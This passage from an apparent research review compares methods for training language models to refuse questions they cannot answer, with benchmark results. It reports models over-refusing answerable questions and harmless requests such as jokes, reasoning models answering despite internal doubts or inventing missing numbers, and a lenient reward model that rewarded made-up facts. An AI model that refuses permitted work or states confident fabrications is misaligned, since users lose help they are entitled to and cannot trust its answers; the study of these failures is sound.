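This is evidence of some transfer, but it doesn't test whether training on several tasks works better than training on one, because they report no HaluEval comparison between a model trained on one dataset and a model trained on all five. HaluEval's questions also come with a background passage, as do those from HotpotQA, one of the five training sets, so the test was closer to the training data than it might seem. Within the five-dataset mixture, the labels made LLaMA-7B about ten points worse on two of the datasets.

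Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on TriviaQA and tested it on 3,610 questions from a different source, Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. The model could reliably answer only 24.7% of these. Before training, when it was simply instructed to refuse questions it couldn't answer, it answered 19.8% correctly and justifiably refused 41.7%. After training, it answered 15.9% correctly and justifiably refused 54.0%.

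On Natural Questions, the trained model refused 72% of the unknown questions, compared with 84% on TriviaQA. It attempted the rest, which made up 21.4% of the test. Most of those answers were presumably wrong, which would put its wrong-answer rate near 20%, against 6% on TriviaQA. Grading errors may account for part of the difference, since the string matching used to grade answers agrees less well with human graders on Natural Questions. Still, one model refused too much in new ParaRel domains and another refused too little on Natural Questions, which suggests that developers can't assume they know whether a model will refuse too much or too little. The choice of training questions also seems to matter, since GeoDe, trained only on TriviaQA, beat plain relabelling on Natural Questions.

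### Questions that have no answer

The strongest results come from unanswerable questions. Zhang and colleagues tested their models on FalseQA, whose questions contradict common sense (such as why mice can catch cats), and on NEC, whose questions are about invented things, such as the lifespan of a "Leogoteo". They also used the unanswerable part of SelfAware. The training data contained no unanswerable questions. With the padding design, the models were "unsure" about 87% to 99% of the questions, depending on the model and the set. With replacement, they refused 98% to almost 100%. The ordinary fine-tuned models refused between 1% and 35%, even though the prompt allowed them to refuse. Cheng and colleagues' model, trained on TriviaQA, refused 98.0% of 8,857 questions about artificial entities in the ALCUNA benchmark.

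These results are weak evidence that the models can tell which questions to refuse. None of the tests included answerable questions, so a model that always refused would have scored 100%. LLaMA-7B with replacement already refused 72% of the ordinary questions in new ParaRel domains and 87% of those in new MMLU subjects, so it was likely to refuse most questions about the Leogoteo too. On ALCUNA, the instruction alone already produced refusals on 91.7% of the questions, and fine-tuning added only about six points. SelfAware contains 2,337 answerable questions, but Zhang and colleagues left them out.

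Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer test in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, using versions of the test sets that include answerable questions. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HotpotQA and then gave it refusal training in the style of Zhang and colleagues. After that training, the model refused unanswerable questions more often than answerable ones, by 20.9 percentage points on FalseQA and 8.9 on NEC. Before the refusal training, the differences were 23.3 and 13.8 points.

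The model's F1 score on NEC almost doubled, from 35.5% to 68.3%, which looks like a great improvement. If the set has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, then

F1 = 2r/(1 + r + f)

where *r* is the share of unanswerable questions the model refuses and *f* is the share of answerable ones. A model that refuses everything has *r* = *f* = 1 and scores 66.7%. Solving for the two shares gives about 24% and 10% before the refusal training, and about 98% and 89% after it. The trained model refused nearly everything about invented things and nearly everything about real ones. Zhang and colleagues' 99% may well have looked the same from the other side.

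The model's refusals were better targeted on SelfAware, where the gap was 51 points, but the gap was already that large before refusal training. When Shi and colleagues started from a model fine-tuned on medical exam questions instead, refusal training reduced the SelfAware gap from 46 points to 29.

A test can be designed to rule out this kind of success. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 263 pairs of tasks, such as rebooking a flight, that differ in one detail. The agent should carry out one task and decline the other, and it gets credit only if it does both. An agent that always declines scores zero. One that declines at random with probability *p* gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. These tasks concern missing instructions and failing tools more than missing facts,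 but the same design would suit tests of refusal training. One could ask about the lifespan of a Leogoteo and of a real animal the model knows about, and give credit only if the model refuses the first question and answers the second.

### Questions that come with documents

Many products search for relevant passages and put them in the prompt. Refusal training on questions without passages can do harm in these products, because the passages affect how readily the model answers.

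In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B with plain relabelling and no passages. They sorted the test questions into known and unknown using Gekhman and colleagues' grades, counting the top two grades as known. They asked each question with no passages, with ten irrelevant passages, and with one useful passage among nine irrelevant ones. Their reported rates correspond to 152 known and 148 unknown questions.

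| Passages in the prompt | Known questions refused: before training | Known questions refused: after training | Unknown questions refused: before training | Unknown questions refused: after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 11% | 5% | 28% |
| Ten irrelevant | 36% | 68% | 37% | 76% |
| One useful, nine irrelevant | 0% | 7% | 0% | 7% |

Irrelevant passages alone made the untrained model refuse over a third of the questions it could have answered. Training nearly doubled that share, and the trained model hardly distinguished known questions from unknown ones. The useful passage removed most of the refusals, but the trained model used it less than the untrained one did, and training lowered the share of questions handled correctly from 86.3% to 83.0%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the model refusing questions it couldn't answer from its weights, even when the passage contained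 the answer.

Adding irrelevant passages to the training prompts helped. With the labels still based on what the model knew, it refused 27% of known questions and 58% of unknown ones when all ten passages were irrelevant, a gap of 31 points instead of 8. But this model also refused 23% of all questions when one passage did contain the answer, so the training had made it refuse too often.

When a model is given a document to answer from, a question can also be unanswerable because the document lacks the answer, even if the model learned it in training. Li, Tang and Yang (2024) built a test of this in *Know the Unknown* by taking pairs of closely related questions and swapping their documents. For instance, a question about the discovery of the photoelectric effect in 1887 might come with a text about the 1905 theory of the effect. They prompted the model to reply "Not Provided" if the document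 was insufficient.

Llama 2 7B Chat identified 58.3% of the questions whose document lacked the answer, and it correctly answered 79.3% of the others. After training with the method from *Alignment for Honesty*, which uses questions without documents, these figures were 61.1% and 74.7%. Training the model to refuse when it lacked knowledge therefore did almost nothing to help it detect when a document lacked the answer.

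Li and colleagues' own method, US-Tuning, trains the model on documents directly. In the first stage, the model only labels each document "Sufficient" or "Insufficient" for its question. In the second, it answers questions with various extra instructions, such as a required tense or length, so that it learns to follow every instruction in the prompt. The finished model replied "Not Provided" to 93.0% of the mismatched questions and still answered 79.7% of the others correctly.

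The US-Tuning paper also suggests that this skill carries over to questions without documents, but the evidence is poor. Its table gives average precision on ParaRel as 43.38 for the untrained model, 54.68 for US-Tuning and 69.54 for R-Tuning. But 43.38 and 69.54 are Zhang and colleagues' figures for the accuracy, not the average precision, of an older model, LLaMA-7B, in new domains after ordinary fine-tuning and after relabelling. On a separate set of 302 questions that the model should decline, US-Tuning raised Llama 2's score from 94.04% to 94.37%, a difference of one question.

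### Its own knowledge or the look of the question?

The model might refuse questions based only on how obscure they look. For example, it might decline every question about small towns, including questions it could answer correctly.

Some of Zhang and colleagues' own measurements support this explanation. They had GPT-3.5 answer each training question five times and measured how much its answers varied. On ParaRel, the average entropy was 0.69 for questions that LLaMA-7B had got wrong and 0.48 for those it had got right. The difference went the same way in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. The "unknown" questions were therefore harder in general, and a model could have learned to recognise them by their difficulty alone. Zhang and colleagues take the result as support for their method, since it teaches the model to be careful with difficult questions, but a model can be careful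 in this way without knowing what it knows.

The wording of a question may itself hint at whether the model will answer correctly. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. It is the exponential of the average of −ln *p* over the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave each token. For LLaMA-7B, the MMLU questions it got right had an average perplexity of 22 and those it got wrong 116, so unusual text was a strong clue that its answer would be wrong. On ParaRel the averages were 46 and 52, so the clue was much weaker.

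Success on new questions doesn't settle what a model has learned. A model that had learned only which kinds of fact to refuse should refuse indiscriminately when the kinds are new. But in the new ParaRel domains, LLaMA-7B refused 84% of the questions it had earlier answered wrongly and 49% of those it had answered correctly, so it had evidently learned something more general. It may have learned to refuse questions about obscure names, which it could recognize in any domain.

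To separate the two explanations, we need questions that are hard in general but that the model can answer, or easy in general but that it can't. Kadavath and colleagues used such questions when they compared two models that knew different facts, and they found a real but small signal specific to each model. However, they trained the models to predict their own success, not to refuse. The results with borrowed labels are consistent with this finding, since Llama 2 learned much of the same behavior from another model's labels as from its own, but gave considerably fewer right answers. It seems likely that models trained to refuse use both kinds of clue and rely heavily on general difficulty, because it is easier to learn.

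A direct test would teach two copies of a model facts about different groups of invented people, then give both copies the same refusal training on real questions. All the names would be equally obscure to anyone who hadn't seen them in training. If each copy answered questions about its own group and refused those about the other, its refusals would have to depend on what it had learned. If both copies refused questions about everyone in both groups, they would be relying on the obscurity of the names.

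### What later training does to the habit

Developers usually fine-tune a model more than once, and a later round can undo many of the refusals. After the first stage of their method, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B on 300 ordinary HotpotQA examples, all with sufficient documents. The share of mismatched questions the model declined fell from 84.4% to 20.9% for Llama 2, from 86.2% to 20.8% for Gemma 2, and from 75.8% to 52.4% for Mistral 7B.

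The same 300 examples left the original Llama 2's refusal rate at 58.3%, so the newly trained habit was much more easily lost than the one the model came with. The newly trained model could still label many documents as insufficient when asked only to do that, so Li and colleagues conclude that it had stopped following the instruction to decline.

Shi and colleagues make a similar argument about facts. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused far less after fine-tuning on HotpotQA, but about 60 steps of refusal training brought the refusals back. Simple classifiers, even those trained on the original model, could still tell answerable from unanswerable questions by the fine-tuned model's internal activity. Shi and colleagues infer that fine-tuning had damaged the model's ability to express its self-knowledge, not the self-knowledge itself.

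Neither observation is strong support. A model can learn to refuse nearly everything in a few training steps, and it seems to have done so on NEC. The classifiers worked on FalseQA, where the clue is a false premise in the question, so they could have succeeded without detecting missing facts. *SEAT*, the method proposed in *Don’t Make It Up* (2025), is based on the opposite finding, that the internal difference between known and unknown facts disappeared after fine-tuning. Both results can be true if a model can lose that difference and still recognize a false premise, such as mice catching cats.

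Shi and colleagues' remedy does better than more refusal training on some tests. It finds the neurons that matter for refusals but not for the new task, and returns them to their values from before the fine-tuning. Each neuron's priority is

priority = s_ref · log(s_ref / s_task)

where s_ref and s_task are the average squared gradients of the loss on refusal examples and on task examples. A large gradient means that changing the neuron would greatly affect the loss. A second step adjusts the restored neurons to fit the rest of the network. On NEC, the gap between refusals of unanswerable and answerable questions rose to 35.8 points, compared with 8.9 after refusal training, and accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 30.3% instead of falling to 27.1%. On FalseQA, however, the gap was slightly smaller than after refusal training.

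Training models to reason at length before answering also seems to reduce refusals. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model shouldn't answer outright, for example because the answer is unknown, a premise is false or a necessary detail is missing. Two reasoning models from early 2025 declined 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. They declined less often even on mathematics problems with necessary information removed, where they often made up the missing numbers.

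In Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, the loss occurred in the final stage. That stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers, reduced appropriate refusals. The earlier stages, supervised fine-tuning and preference training, had mostly increased them, except on questions with missing context. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that such rewards encourage models to give definite answers, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring. Allowing one of the reasoning models more tokens to think raised its accuracy on answerable questions but left its refusals unchanged or made them rarer.

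The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but answer it anyway. A system prompt describing when to decline increased refusals in both reasoning and ordinary models, with little increase in needless refusals.

None of the models in *AbstentionBench* had been separately trained to say "I don't know" using their own known and unknown facts, so it is unclear how much of that habit would survive reasoning training. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model could lose it quickly if every later training example has an answer. Keeping some refusals in the later training data would be a simple precaution, but the model would have to be tested again to choose them, since the later training may have changed what it knows.

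## What can be done when one answer contains many facts?

A request such as "Tell me about Ernest Holmes" can't be sorted into known or unknown, because a model may know what he founded but not where he was born. Training on a full biography trains the model to state a birthplace it doesn't know, while training on "I don't know" trains it to withhold what it does know. One remedy is to sort the individual claims instead of the questions, and to train on a response that contains only the known ones. Kang and colleagues considered this in 2024 but expected such responses to be expensive to collect. By 2026, a language model could write them for about a cent each.

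### One response, claim by claim

Becker and colleagues call their version Recall Rewrite. They began with 3,468 prompts and human-written responses from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. A stronger model, gpt-5-mini, splits each response into claims and sets aside those that need no factual knowledge, such as opinions. For each remaining claim, it writes five questions that shouldn't give away the answer. The starting model answers each question twice, and gpt-5-mini judges whether each answer states the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A claim counts as known if

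n_state ≥ 2 and n_contradict ≤ 2

where n_state is the number of questions with at least one answer that states the claim, and n_contradict is the number with at least one answer that contradicts it.

Suppose the training response is "Ernest Holmes founded Science of Mind. He was born in Lincoln, Maine, in 1887, and died in 1960." The counts in this table are invented.

| Claim | Questions with a stating answer | Questions with a contradicting answer | Result |
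|---|---|---|---|
| He founded Science of Mind | 5 | 0 | Kept |
| He was born in Lincoln, Maine | 1 | 4 | Removed |
| He was born in 1887 | 4 | 2 | Kept |
| He died in 1960 | 3 | 3 | Removed |

The stronger model then edits the response as little as possible, so that it reads "Ernest Holmes founded Science of Mind. He was born in 1887." If the prompt had asked only where Holmes was born, nothing useful would remain, and the response would become "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

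The test is fairly strict. If every answer either states or contradicts the claim, a model that picks at random between two options passes about 10% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time passes about 75% of the time. The test removes true claims as readily as false ones. For example, one response correctly gave dark matter's share of the matter in the universe as about 85%. The test removed this claim because the starting model answered 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of the universe's mass and energy combined.

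With Qwen 3 4B as the starting model, 79% of the factual claims counted as known, and 302 responses became refusals. Some of these refusals were mistakes. In seven cases, gpt-5-mini refused even though no claim had been removed. One of these was a logic puzzle about whether somebody who has eaten no food has eaten pizza. In 114 cases, at most a quarter of the factual claims had been removed, and more than half of those responses contained code. Questions that asked for too much also caused errors. The model gave the right year for Warsaw becoming the capital in nine answers out of ten, but the questions also asked for the city, and three wrong cities were enough to remove the claim.

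### Better answers or fewer biographies?

Becker and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen 3 4B on the original responses and another on the rewritten ones, then asked each for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. A program split the biographies into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. Recall Rewrite raised the share of true claims from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the number of true claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, and refusals rose from 4 to 252.

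The headline score rose much more, from 34.1 to 76.4. This score, FActScore, is the average share of true claims per biography, and here a refusal counts as 100% true. A model that refused all 500 requests would therefore score 100. Without the refusals, the Recall Rewrite model averages

(500 × 76.4 − 252 × 100) / 248 ≈ 52.4

Even this comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the 248 people the Recall Rewrite model wrote about were better known to it than the rest. For the same 248 people, the ordinary model averaged 14.7 true claims and 15.6 false ones, so 49% of its claims were true. The Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true claims and 8.0 false ones, or 56% true. For these people, the gain is about 8 percentage points rather than 42.

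Most refusals were justified. The ordinary model had written about 248 of the 252 people involved, and for 224 of those 248, fewer than 40% of its claims were true. For example, it had described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer. Only one refusal was clearly about someone the model knew well, Brazil's president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

The ordinary model made about 9,000 false claims and the Recall Rewrite model about 2,000, a reduction of about 7,000. The Recall Rewrite model avoided roughly 5,100 of these by refusing some biographies entirely, which also lost about 1,400 true claims. It avoided the rest by writing shorter biographies, which lost about 1,100 more true claims. Flat refusal prevented most of the false claims, even though it seemed poorly suited to biographies, because many of these people were so obscure that the model knew almost nothing about them.

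In the biographies it still wrote, the model left out 49% of the false claims but also 30% of the true ones. It was more selective on WildHalu, a set of 500 varied subjects, from medicines to software. About half of these subjects have no Wikipedia page. On subjects that both models answered, it left out 42% of the false claims and 19% of the true ones. It refused to answer about 55 of the 500 subjects, including the blood thinner Lovenox, about which all 21 of the ordinary model's claims were true.

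The model also refused some prompts that need no facts. On a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for things like jokes and poems. These refusals account for its entire loss of about three points on the test. The rewritten training set contained a refusal to tell a funny joke.

### How much depends on the known claims?

To test whether unknown claims cause the errors, Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same prompts. Each set had 302 refusals and 1,777 other responses, and the sets differed only in the share of factual claims in those other responses that were known.

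| Known claims in training | True claims, biographies | Refusals, biographies | True claims, WildHalu | Refusals, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 | 84.7% | 97 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 | 78.7% | 45 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 | 79.0% | 22 |

The training data included 302 refusals in every case, but the model learned to refuse prompts about obscure people only when the other responses contained no unknown claims. This fits Kang and colleagues' account of the blind guess, since responses full of unknown claims give the model many examples of answering unfamiliar prompts anyway.

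Going from 50% to 0% barely changed accuracy, although we would expect a larger change if each unknown claim did harm separately. The training responses also got shorter, from an average of 16.5 claims to 12.6, which might hide part of the effect. The 51.8% covers only the 286 people the model did not decline to write about, so some of that gain again comes from easier subjects.

The number of refusals in training matters too. With the same filter but 100 refusals instead of 302, the trained model refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and the share of true claims fell from 56.2% to 43.9%.

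Recall Rewrite had a similar but smaller effect on OLMo 3 7B, an open model from a different developer. The share of claims in biographies that were true rose from 37.3% to 47.3%, but the number of true claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730 and refusals rose from 3 to 120. The final version released by OLMo's developers did better on biographies, with 4,860 true claims, or 51.8% of all its claims. On WildHalu, Recall Rewrite did better, with 82.7% of claims true against 78.5%. The developers' version had different and much more extensive training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the rewriting.

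Becker and colleagues also ran the Qwen models on UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. It includes FalseQA, NEC and RefuNQ, which replaces some of the nouns in real questions with invented words. These refusal rates were calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Test | Unanswerable refused: ordinary | Unanswerable refused: Recall Rewrite | Answerable refused: ordinary | Answerable refused: Recall Rewrite |
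|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| NEC | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| RefuNQ | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

The gap between the two kinds of question widened by about 8 points on NEC and 5 on RefuNQ, but narrowed by about 4 on FalseQA. The model became somewhat better at telling them apart on the first two tests, but it mostly changed by refusing more often. Its F1 scores of 69 to 70 are just above the 67 a model would get by refusing every question.

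### Training a model on its own words

An easier way to avoid unknown claims is to let the starting model write the training responses. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) first tested this on biographies with Llama 2 7B. When the model could look things up, 55% of the facts in its biographies were true, compared with 39% when it wrote from memory. But after training on the looked-up biographies, only 36% of the model's facts were true, compared with 38% after training on those written from memory. Training the model to prefer the looked-up biographies to its own lowered the share to 24%, presumably because the looked-up biographies contained facts the model didn't know.

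The full method first has a model decide which prompts need factual answers. The starting model then writes the responses to those prompts, guided by five examples, while the other prompts keep their human-written responses. With Llama 2 70B, this reduced false claims per biography from 26.8 to 19.5, while true claims fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. The model did not get worse at following instructions. A second stage of preference training improved the results further.

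Becker and colleagues found no such benefit when they repeated the supervised stage with Qwen 3 4B. A model's own responses include its errors, and a small model probably makes more of them, so training on its own text may just reinforce its guesses. Their Evidence Rewrite method therefore removes unsupported claims. The starting model writes a response and then a longer one, gpt-4o-mini compares each claim with Wikipedia, and a rewritten response keeps only the supported claims. The resulting training text is mostly true, but the check can't distinguish a lucky guess from a fact the model reliably knows.

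### Cutting the least certain claims

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, kept the human-written responses and estimated the model's familiarity with each claim from its token probabilities, without asking any questions. For each token *x* in a claim, they compute

c(x) = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradiction)]

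where the probabilities are those of the likeliest tokens at that point, grouped by whether they would preserve or contradict the claim. The uncertainty of the claim is 1 − ∏ c(x), multiplying over its tokens. Take the claim that Paris has 2 million inhabitants. If the model gives "2" a probability of 0.4 and other numbers 0.4 in total, then *c* is 0.5 for that token. If it is sure of the rest, the claim's uncertainty is 0.5.

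Their method, UNIT-cut, removes the most uncertain quarter of all claims and has another model rewrite what remains. This cutoff is as arbitrary as the one-half cutoff in R-Tuning-U, since a model might know far more or far less than 75% of the claims. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on a set of long expert-style answers, UNIT-cut raised the share of true claims in its biographies from 50% to 71%. The gain for Qwen2.5 14B was only 5 percentage points, and a judge model rated both models' biographies as less informative.

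A second version, UNIT-ref, keeps every claim and lists the uncertain ones at the end, similar to the "I am unsure" in Zhang and colleagues' padding design. The trained models wrote these lists but were poor at picking out false claims. The average of the share of false claims they listed and the share of true claims they left off was 49% to 55%, compared with 50% for listing claims at random. Even with the best cut-off, the uncertainty measure itself would rarely have scored above 65%, so much of the problem lies in the measure.

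Becker and colleagues' figures allow a direct comparison of these methods on Qwen 3 4B. The number of false claims is calculated from the number and share of true ones.

| Training responses | Biographies: true | Biographies: false | Biographies: refused | WildHalu: true | WildHalu: false | WildHalu: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,061 | 9,000 | 4 | 8,059 | 2,500 | 2 |
| FLAME | 5,066 | 9,800 | 6 | 7,882 | 2,900 | 6 |
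| Evidence Rewrite | 3,663 | 5,000 | 6 | 7,842 | 1,900 | 1 |
| UNIT-cut | 5,043 | 6,100 | 3 | 8,111 | 1,900 | 0 |
| Recall Rewrite | 2,561 | 2,000 | 252 | 6,157 | 1,200 | 55 |

Recall Rewrite leaves by far the fewest false claims, but UNIT-cut removes about a third of the false claims in biographies while losing almost no true ones. Switching from UNIT-cut to Recall Rewrite loses 0.6 true claims for each additional false claim removed in biographies, and 2.7 on WildHalu. For questions on a wide range of subjects, as in WildHalu, UNIT-cut is therefore the better choice unless a false claim does nearly three times as much harm as a true one does good.

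Recall Rewrite is relatively inexpensive. Becker and colleagues paid $44 for gpt-5-mini to process all 3,468 responses. At that rate, a million responses would cost about $13,000, plus the computing for the starting model's answers. Becker and colleagues still consider the method too expensive for large training sets, and they tested it only on single prompts in English.

### Scoring each fact

Before these rewriting methods, Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which avoided the need to write new responses. They scored each fact in a biography as they had scored answers in their short-answer experiments, giving 2 points if it was true and −3 if it was false. Checking every fact against documents during training would have been too slow, so they trained a reward model to predict the score.

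Reward models also learn a default guess for how to score unfamiliar facts. One reward model was trained on biographies by GPT-3.5, which contained many correct facts that were unfamiliar to the reward model. It learned to score unfamiliar facts too high, so the language model being trained with it could get a high reward by making things up. Kang and colleagues then trained a second reward model, which they called conservative, on biographies by Llama 2 7B, the same model they had built the reward model from. Llama's biographies of unfamiliar people were mostly wrong, so the second reward model learned to give unfamiliar facts low scores.

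| Training of Llama 2 7B | True facts, biographies | True facts, film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the conservative reward model still gave at least as many true facts as the one trained with supervised fine-tuning. Asked about the film *The Whales of August*, it said only that the film concerns two elderly sisters living together in Maine, while the supervised model added a town and character names, some of them wrong. Caution may not be the only reason for the gain, because the conservative reward model was also trained on text much more like the text it had to score, which could have made it more accurate in general.

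### What Meta did with Llama 3

Meta used knowledge-matched data to train a commercial model family, Llama 3, but it sorted questions rather than individual claims. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta took passages from the pre-training data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one. Llama 3 answered each question several times without the passage, then used the passage to judge whether its answers were correct and how informative they were. If the answers were consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal for the training set.

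Because the questions come from the pre-training data, they concern facts the model has at least encountered. The passage also supplies an answer to grade against, so nobody has to collect a trivia set. Meta acknowledged that the passage may be wrong, and added a small amount of labelled data on sensitive topics where false statements are common. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) uses a simpler version as a baseline, which amounts to plain relabelling with one sampled answer per question.

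Meta does not report the method's effect separately. Further training may weaken the refusals it produced. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from the same family, refused far less often after Shi and colleagues fine-tuned it on HotpotQA.

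## How does it compare with leaving unknown facts out, preference training and reinforcement learning?

Relabelling gives the model one fixed response to each training question. Developers can instead leave the unknown facts out, show the model a better and a worse response to the same question, or let the model respond and then score its response. This table shows what each method does with the question about Benedict, which PaLM 2-S never answered correctly.

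| Method | Signal for "Where is Benedict located?" | What sets the model's caution |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | "I don't know" is the target | The knowledge threshold and the share of refusals |
| Leaving unknown facts out | None | Nothing, as the training set contains no refusals |
| Preference training | "I don't know" is better than "Louisiana" | The threshold and the mix of pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | "Louisiana" scores lower than "I don't know" | The points for each outcome |

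### Leaving unknown facts out

Gekhman and colleagues prevented most of the harm from long training by deleting the Unknown examples from their training sets. Accuracy after 50 epochs stayed close to its early peak. Stopping training at the early peak protects the model about as well and doesn't require sorting the questions into known and unknown.

Neither approach teaches the model to refuse. A model trained only on the Known half of the half-and-half set would still get about 57% of the test questions wrong, compared with 22% after relabelling. Deletion is therefore better only if the harm from a wrong answer is below relabelling's break-even point, about a fifth of the value of a right answer. Deletion also doesn't save any labelling, because developers have to find the unknown facts before they can delete them.

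### Pairs of better and worse responses

Cheng and colleagues began preference training with supervised fine-tuning on half of their relabelled TriviaQA questions. They then sampled several responses from this model to each question in the other half and paired them. They preferred one of the model's correct answers to "I don't know" when the question was known, and "I don't know" to one of its wrong answers when the question was unknown. The preferred responses therefore contain no facts that are new to the model, apart from any extra details in its own answers.

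Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on these pairs with the loss

L = −ln σ(β ln[P(y₊)/P_ref(y₊)] − β ln[P(y₋)/P_ref(y₋)])

where y₊ is the better response and y₋ the worse one. P is the probability that the model gives a response, P_ref is the probability before this stage of training, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls when the better response gains probability relative to the worse one. It can fall even if both become less probable, which may be why the model sometimes failed to reproduce the refusal sentence. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by adding the ordinary SFT loss on the better responses.

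They also trained a reward model on the pairs to score individual responses, and used it in two ways. Best-of-ten sampling generates ten responses from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, changes the model itself so that its responses score higher. The table gives percentages of all test questions for Llama-2-7b-chat.

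| Method | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: justified refusals | TriviaQA: truthful rate | Natural Questions: right | Natural Questions: justified refusals | Natural Questions: truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 | 19.75 | 41.72 | 61.47 |
| SFT | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 | 15.93 | 53.99 | 69.92 |
| DPO | 39.30 | 38.59 | 77.89 | 20.91 | 45.60 | 66.51 |
| PPO | 35.90 | 40.57 | 76.47 | 23.13 | 42.08 | 65.21 |
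| Best of ten | 38.37 | 40.59 | 78.96 | 20.55 | 47.40 | 67.95 |

All three methods gave far more right answers than SFT, probably because half of what the model learns from the preference pairs is not to over-refuse. For a known question, SFT shows the model a correct answer, but preference training also marks "I don't know" as the worse response.

SFT had a higher truthful rate than DPO on Natural Questions. Cheng and colleagues explain that preference training makes the model answer more questions, and three-quarters of the questions in that test were unknown to it. DPO's rate of justified refusals was about 8 points lower than SFT's on both tests, while its rate of right answers was 10.7 points higher on TriviaQA but only 5.0 points higher on Natural Questions.

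The truthful rate doesn't show how many of the remaining responses were wrong. On TriviaQA, the unknown questions that the DPO model attempted made up 16.4% of the test, compared with 8.8% for the SFT model. If the DPO model got about a third of those right, as the SFT model did, its wrong-answer rate would be about 11%, compared with 6% after SFT and roughly 22% with the prompt alone. DPO would then have gained two right answers over SFT for each extra wrong one, and would give more right answers and fewer wrong ones than prompting.

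DPO's advantage is smaller on questions that a model shouldn't answer at all. *TIAR* (2026) compares DPO with relabelling on six kinds of question from AbstentionBench. For Llama 3.1 8B, its F1 score for refusals was about 2 points higher than relabelling's on four kinds and almost the same on the other two.

### When does answering pay?

Suppose that in reinforcement learning a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer −*c*. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)·*c* points on average, which is above zero when

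p > c/(1 + c)

This is the same threshold as in the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, and Kang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment was an early instance. Some studies fix the penalty at −1 and change the reward for refusing, *r*. Answering then pays when p − (1 − p) > r, or

p > (1 + r)/2

The developer can therefore set the penalty for a wrong answer directly, at least in theory. But the penalty only encourages the model to act on its confidence. If that confidence doesn't predict at all which questions the model will get right, no penalty can teach it to refuse mainly the ones it would get wrong.

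A widely used algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) shows how this signal differs from a fixed label. The model generates a group of responses to the same question, and each response *i* receives an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. Suppose the model answers a question correctly twice, answers it incorrectly five times and refuses once, with rewards of 1, −1 and 0 respectively. The mean reward is −0.375, so the refusal's advantage is about +0.44 after dividing by the standard deviation. If the model later gives five correct answers, two incorrect ones and one refusal, the mean is +0.375 and the refusal's advantage is about −0.44. Training now makes refusal less probable because the model has improved.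 A relabelled question would keep "I don't know" as its target even after the model could usually answer it correctly.

In their 2024 paper *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues continued pre-training with a signal that also depends on the model's current predictions. They added a special "I don't know" token to the vocabulary. When the model's most probable next token is wrong, the training target moves some probability from the correct token to the special one. The method works on ordinary text and doesn't need a set of known and unknown questions.

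### TruthRL against relabelling

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared relabelling with GRPO using rewards of +1, 0 and −1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from CRAG, a benchmark for answering with retrieved web pages, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. For relabelling, they sampled 256 responses per question and counted the question as unknown only if every response was wrong. These are average percentages over the four tests, with the models given no documents.

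| Training | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: refused | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| SFT on true answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0 |
| Relabelling | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, −1 for refusals | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| TruthRL, 0 for refusals | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

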